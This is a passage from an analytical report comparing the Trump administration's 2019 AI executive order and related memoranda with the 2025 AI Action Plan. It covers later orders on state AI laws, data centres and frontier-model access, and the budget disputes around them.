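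M-25-21 relies on the 2020 order and is linked to the 2019 order through M-21-06. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the 2025 memoranda back to the 2019 order, which is reasonable as a history of Trump's AI policy but less specific than what the documents show.

### The first-term duties that still applied

GAO's 2025 review allows a more direct test of what remained of the 2019 order. The auditors listed 94 federal AI requirements that were current in July 2025 and affected the whole government. Grouped by source, they were:

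| Source | Requirements |
|---|---|
| EO 13859 (2019) | 13 |
| EO 13960 (2020) | 3 |
| National AI Initiative Act | 19 |
| AI in Government Act | 3 |
| Statutes passed under Biden | 13 |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | 38 |
| July 2025 order on "woke AI" | 5 |

Orders and statutes from Trump's first term thus account for 38 of the 94, the same number as the two new memoranda. The 13 from the 2019 order mostly concern research budgets, access to data and computing, and training, and none of them limits regulation. GAO also reviewed M-21-06, which does limit regulation, but listed nothing from it because the memo's deadline had long passed and GAO counted only duties with work remaining.

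The number of duties is a poor measure of their effect. Most of the duties from EO 13859 fall on the "implementing agencies" that OSTP had designated without telling them, and several require an agency only to consider or explore something. One requires the Select Committee on AI to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which OSTP says no longer exists. GAO kept that duty on its list because the 2019 order "remains in effect".

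## How closely does the 2025 AI Action Plan follow the 2019 approach?

Michael Kratsios is the clearest link between the 2019 initiative and the AI Action Plan. He joined the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became chief technology officer in 2019, as Hendrix (2025) recounts in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. He also served as acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon. Kratsios became a managing director at Scale AI, a data company, after Trump left office in 2021. The Senate confirmed him as director of OSTP on March 25, 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), and he signed the plan with two others four months later.

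In his *Statement of Michael J.K. Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios told the Senate before his confirmation that during the first term he had led the national initiative on AI and drafted "non-regulatory guidance for emerging technologies". That description fits M-21-06, the memorandum on private AI that Vought signed, although Kratsios didn't name it. Nextgov's *OSTP director nominee promises to center 'American leadership' in emerging tech work* (2025) reports that he told senators a good technology strategy has four parts: research, regulation, international collaboration and the workforce. All four appear in some form in the 2019 order.

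He has also connected the two strategies. In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2025), he called the plan "a giant leap furthering the first steps" that Trump took in 2018 with the American AI Initiative. The year is wrong, since Trump signed EO 13859 in February 2019. Kratsios used almost the same line in his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology* in January 2026, but referred only to Trump's "first term". His testimony shows that one of the plan's authors regards it as a continuation, but he was speaking for the administration, and the comparison flatters his own earlier work.

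Lynne Parker is a second link between the 2019 initiative and the 2025 plan. She worked on AI at OSTP in Trump's first term, became the first director of the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021, and kept that job under Biden until 2022. She returned to OSTP in 2025 as its principal deputy director. Two of the plan's signatories, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, had no part in the 2019 initiative. Sacks was a Silicon Valley investor before Trump chose him as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Rubio, who signed as acting national security adviser, was a senator in 2019.

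The White House had already claimed in its January 2025 fact sheet that EO 14179 built on the 2019 initiative. Kratsios also claimed that his budget priorities had led the government to double its research spending on AI and quantum science.

### The plan beside the 2019 order

The administration released the plan on July 23, 2025. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 recommended actions. The plan resembles the 2019 order, EO 13859, in places, but none of the 30 footnotes in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) cites that order, EO 13960 or M-21-06. One footnote cites the defense law that contained the National AI Initiative Act, but only for a section on semiconductor research.

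| Area | EO 13859 (2019) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Make AI a priority in research budgets | Write a new national research plan; fund new approaches to AI and work on how models function | Likeness |
| Data and computing | Open federal data and give AI priority on government supercomputers | Build large scientific datasets; give researchers access to private computing | Likeness |
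| Regulation | Have OMB guide regulators, and reduce barriers to AI | Find and repeal rules that hinder AI; consider states' AI laws when awarding funds | Likeness |
| Standards | Have NIST plan federal work on technical standards | Develop standards for fields such as healthcare; oppose Chinese influence in standards bodies | Likeness |
| Workforce | Favor AI in fellowships and training | Teach AI skills, retrain displaced workers, train electricians and technicians | Likeness |
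| Public trust | Protect civil liberties, privacy and American values | Buy AI that is "objective"; protect free speech | Weak likeness |
| Protection from rivals | Write an action plan, which may be classified | Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment; help companies guard against theft | Likeness |

The two documents are most alike in their approach to regulation, but the 2025 plan goes further. M-21-06 mainly gave agencies a test to apply before they wrote a new rule. The plan directs OMB to work with every agency to revise or repeal existing regulations, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, in case they rest on legal theories that burden AI companies. The plan told OSTP to ask businesses which federal rules got in their way, and OSTP, led by Kratsios, issued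 that request in September 2025.

Several other items in the plan originated before or after the 2019 order. The Obama administration published the first national AI research plan in 2016, so a new edition continues a practice older than the Initiative. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data, began with the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a task force to study the idea. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024, under Biden, and the 2025 plan recommends turning it into a lasting program. The plan also points agencies to OMB's "pre-existing" AI use case inventory, which goes back to EO 13960. The research resource and the inventory, which stem from a statute and an order at the end of Trump's first term, are better evidence of that term's legacy than the shared headings are.

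The headings may also reflect ideas that both parties in Congress supported by 2025, which the administration could have reached without drawing on the 2019 initiative. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu made 89 recommendations on AI. According to the House Science Committee, many of them align with the plan, including those on computing for researchers, AI education in schools and better methods of testing AI.

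Kratsios has come close to one of the 2019 order's less widely shared provisions, which gave American citizens preference in fellowships. In January 2026 he told Congress that his office wanted federal research money to go to American scientists and students. McKenzie (2026) writes in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* that it was unclear whether he meant a new citizenship requirement, and that OSTP didn't answer her question about it.

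### From civil liberties to ideological bias

The phrase "civil liberties" recurs in the 2019 order but appears only once in the 2025 plan, in the passage on scientific datasets. "American values" remains in a section heading, but alongside free speech instead of privacy. In line with EO 14179, the AI Action Plan calls for AI systems to "pursue objective truth rather than social engineering agendas".

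The 2019 language was about what AI might do to a person's rights, for example through surveillance, while the 2025 language is mostly about what a chatbot tells its users. To put this into practice, the plan recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The revision would change the federal guidance that many organizations use to identify AI risks, but not any company's legal duties, because the framework is voluntary.

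Trump turned the first recommendation into an order the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its requirements are milder than its title suggests. According to the House Science Committee, a developer can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing certain information about its model, such as evaluation results. There is still some tension in defending free expression by having officials judge whether a model is objective. EO 13859 contained nothing similar, though agencies were not yet buying chatbots in 2019.

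### Power, exports and frontier models

A third of the plan concerns the physical infrastructure of AI, which the 2019 order barely touched. Trump's first-term advisers treated computing policy as a matter of giving researchers time on government supercomputers. By 2025, companies were building data centers so large that electricity and permits had become the bottleneck. The plan recommends exempting many data center projects from lengthy environmental review, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power plants running and connecting new ones to the grid faster. A second order of July 23 directs agencies to ease permitting for data center projects that need more than 100 megawatts, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes, or that have $500 million committed by their main sponsor. Agencies may also offer these projects financial support.

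The third order of that day created a program to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. The 2019 order had also promised to open foreign markets to American AI, but it set up no mechanism for doing so. Under the new program, groups of companies propose packages and the Commerce and State Departments help sell them abroad. In January 2026, Kratsios said a request for proposals would go to industry soon and that buyers could use the packages to develop "sovereign AI capabilities". The plan pairs these sales with stricter controls on rivals, and recommends tariffs and other pressure on allies that sell to China what the United States won't.

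The plan's approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, draws more on Biden's policies than on those of the first Trump term. The plan describes the inner workings of these systems as "poorly understood" and recommends a research program on interpreting and controlling them. It also calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to keep testing models for dangerous capabilities. It further recommends requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Biden had started work on such screening in EO 14110.

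Biden's reporting rule was mandatory for developers, but the 2025 plan has the center evaluate models "in partnership with" them, which leaves companies free to refuse. This is consistent with the preference for voluntary measures in M-21-06.

### The research promise and the budget

EO 13859 set no spending figure, so the administration's main evidence that the approach worked is Kratsios's claim that spending doubled. The claim is hard to assess because he combined AI with quantum science and gave neither a starting year nor a dollar figure. Congress also decides what agencies can spend, so it shares the credit for any increase.

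The second Trump administration has funded some of the plan's research goals. The National Science Foundation offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories that use AI. It also committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from the chip company Nvidia, to build open AI models for science. In late 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines federal scientific data with government supercomputers to speed up research. Kratsios called it the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo program.

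Critics contrasted these projects with proposed cuts elsewhere in the budget. The administration's 2026 budget request would have cut NIST by 28 percent, McKenzie reported. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, put the cut at $325 million and 500 jobs in the agency's laboratories, according to the hearing record in Lima-Strong (2026), *Transcript*. "We're destroying our research capacity", she told Kratsios. Other Democrats asked how staff losses would affect the plan, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). Kratsios replied that Trump had always treated AI as a critical research priority in his attempts to "right-size" the budget, and pointed to the Genesis Mission.

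His reply answers only part of the criticism. An administration can protect AI projects while cutting research as a whole, and in that narrow sense keep the promise of 2019. But more than a dozen of the plan's recommendations, including those on standards, evaluation and security, depend on NIST or the AI center inside it. Cutting the agency by over a quarter would have made them harder to carry out. In January 2026 Congress was on course to keep NIST's funding roughly level, which would support that part of the plan better than the president's budget request.

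The dispute has since widened from AI to science in general. In an October 2026 interview, Kratsios argued that science was slowing down and that the private sector should play a larger part in it. Donovan (2026), in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak and warns that others can easily use the argument as a weapon. In November, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat expected to lead the House Science Committee, said the committee would have "a lot to cover" on the administration's research cuts (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, 2026).

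### State AI laws

Light federal regulation does little for companies if states write their own rules, a problem Vought had already raised in M-21-06. The Action Plan added a financial threat by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds. But it also says the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

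Trump went further on December 11, 2025, when he signed EO 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatens to withhold federal broadband money from them. Congress had already considered blocking state AI laws twice, first in that summer's tax and spending bill and then in the annual defense bill. Lawmakers removed the language both times after opposition from both parties.

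EO 14365 also directs Kratsios and Sacks to draft a law that would replace state AI rules with a national standard, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Kratsios told the House that the proposal should leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers, and state governments' own use of AI. He argued that the policy protects small firms because only "deep-pocketed" technology companies can cope with a patchwork of state laws.

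Lofgren called the order unconstitutional because it lets the administration, rather than Congress, decide which state laws are too burdensome and redirect billions of dollars accordingly. She also argued that Washington should not stop states from protecting people while Congress passes nothing itself. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also said that an executive order can't preempt state legislation. The order has the same weakness as M-21-06, because only Congress can create new powers to displace state law. Kratsios's argument about small firms may be sound, but it supports passing a statute rather than issuing an executive order. In October 2026 Congress still had not passed a broad AI law, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

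EO 14365 is nevertheless the clearest case of a 2020 idea growing into a major policy. Vought's memo discussed state laws only in a short passage, but five years later the same concern had its own executive order, which relied on lawsuits and funding to address it.

### Early access and export controls

In June 2026 the administration moved in the opposite direction on the most advanced models. Trump signed an order that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents mainly as a way to strengthen cyber defenses. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order also calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

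On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's description of the result as licensing in practice is reasonable, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best models for weeks will hesitate to refuse a nominally voluntary request.

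These actions are hard to reconcile with the presumption against regulation in M-21-06. They also went further than Biden's reporting rule, which never required a company to take a model off the market.

The administration can partly defend the export controls by pointing to the 2019 order. In it, Trump set out to remove barriers for American companies and to keep critical technology away from rivals, and he assigned these aims to different officials. The aims rarely conflicted when the technology was chips or research data. But once officials came to see a commercial model as dangerous in the wrong hands, protecting it meant restricting the company that made it. The export controls therefore follow the second aim at the expense of the first.

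The administration still publicly advocates light regulation. According to *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026), it usually defends this position by saying that the leading AI companies can police themselves. In late September 2026, Trump said that the heads of several companies had signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and outside reviews of their work.

The people in charge have changed too. Sacks left his post earlier in 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his new AI czar and head of a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, a Pentagon post Kratsios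 once held in an acting capacity. Clayton opposes a pause in AI development but calls the technology a "national security issue", NPR reported. In late November he also took over the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

Kratsios still runs OSTP and oversees the Action Plan. But in 2019 Trump had a committee of officials from the main research agencies coordinate AI policy, and by the end of 2026 he had given that job to the head of the intelligence agencies.
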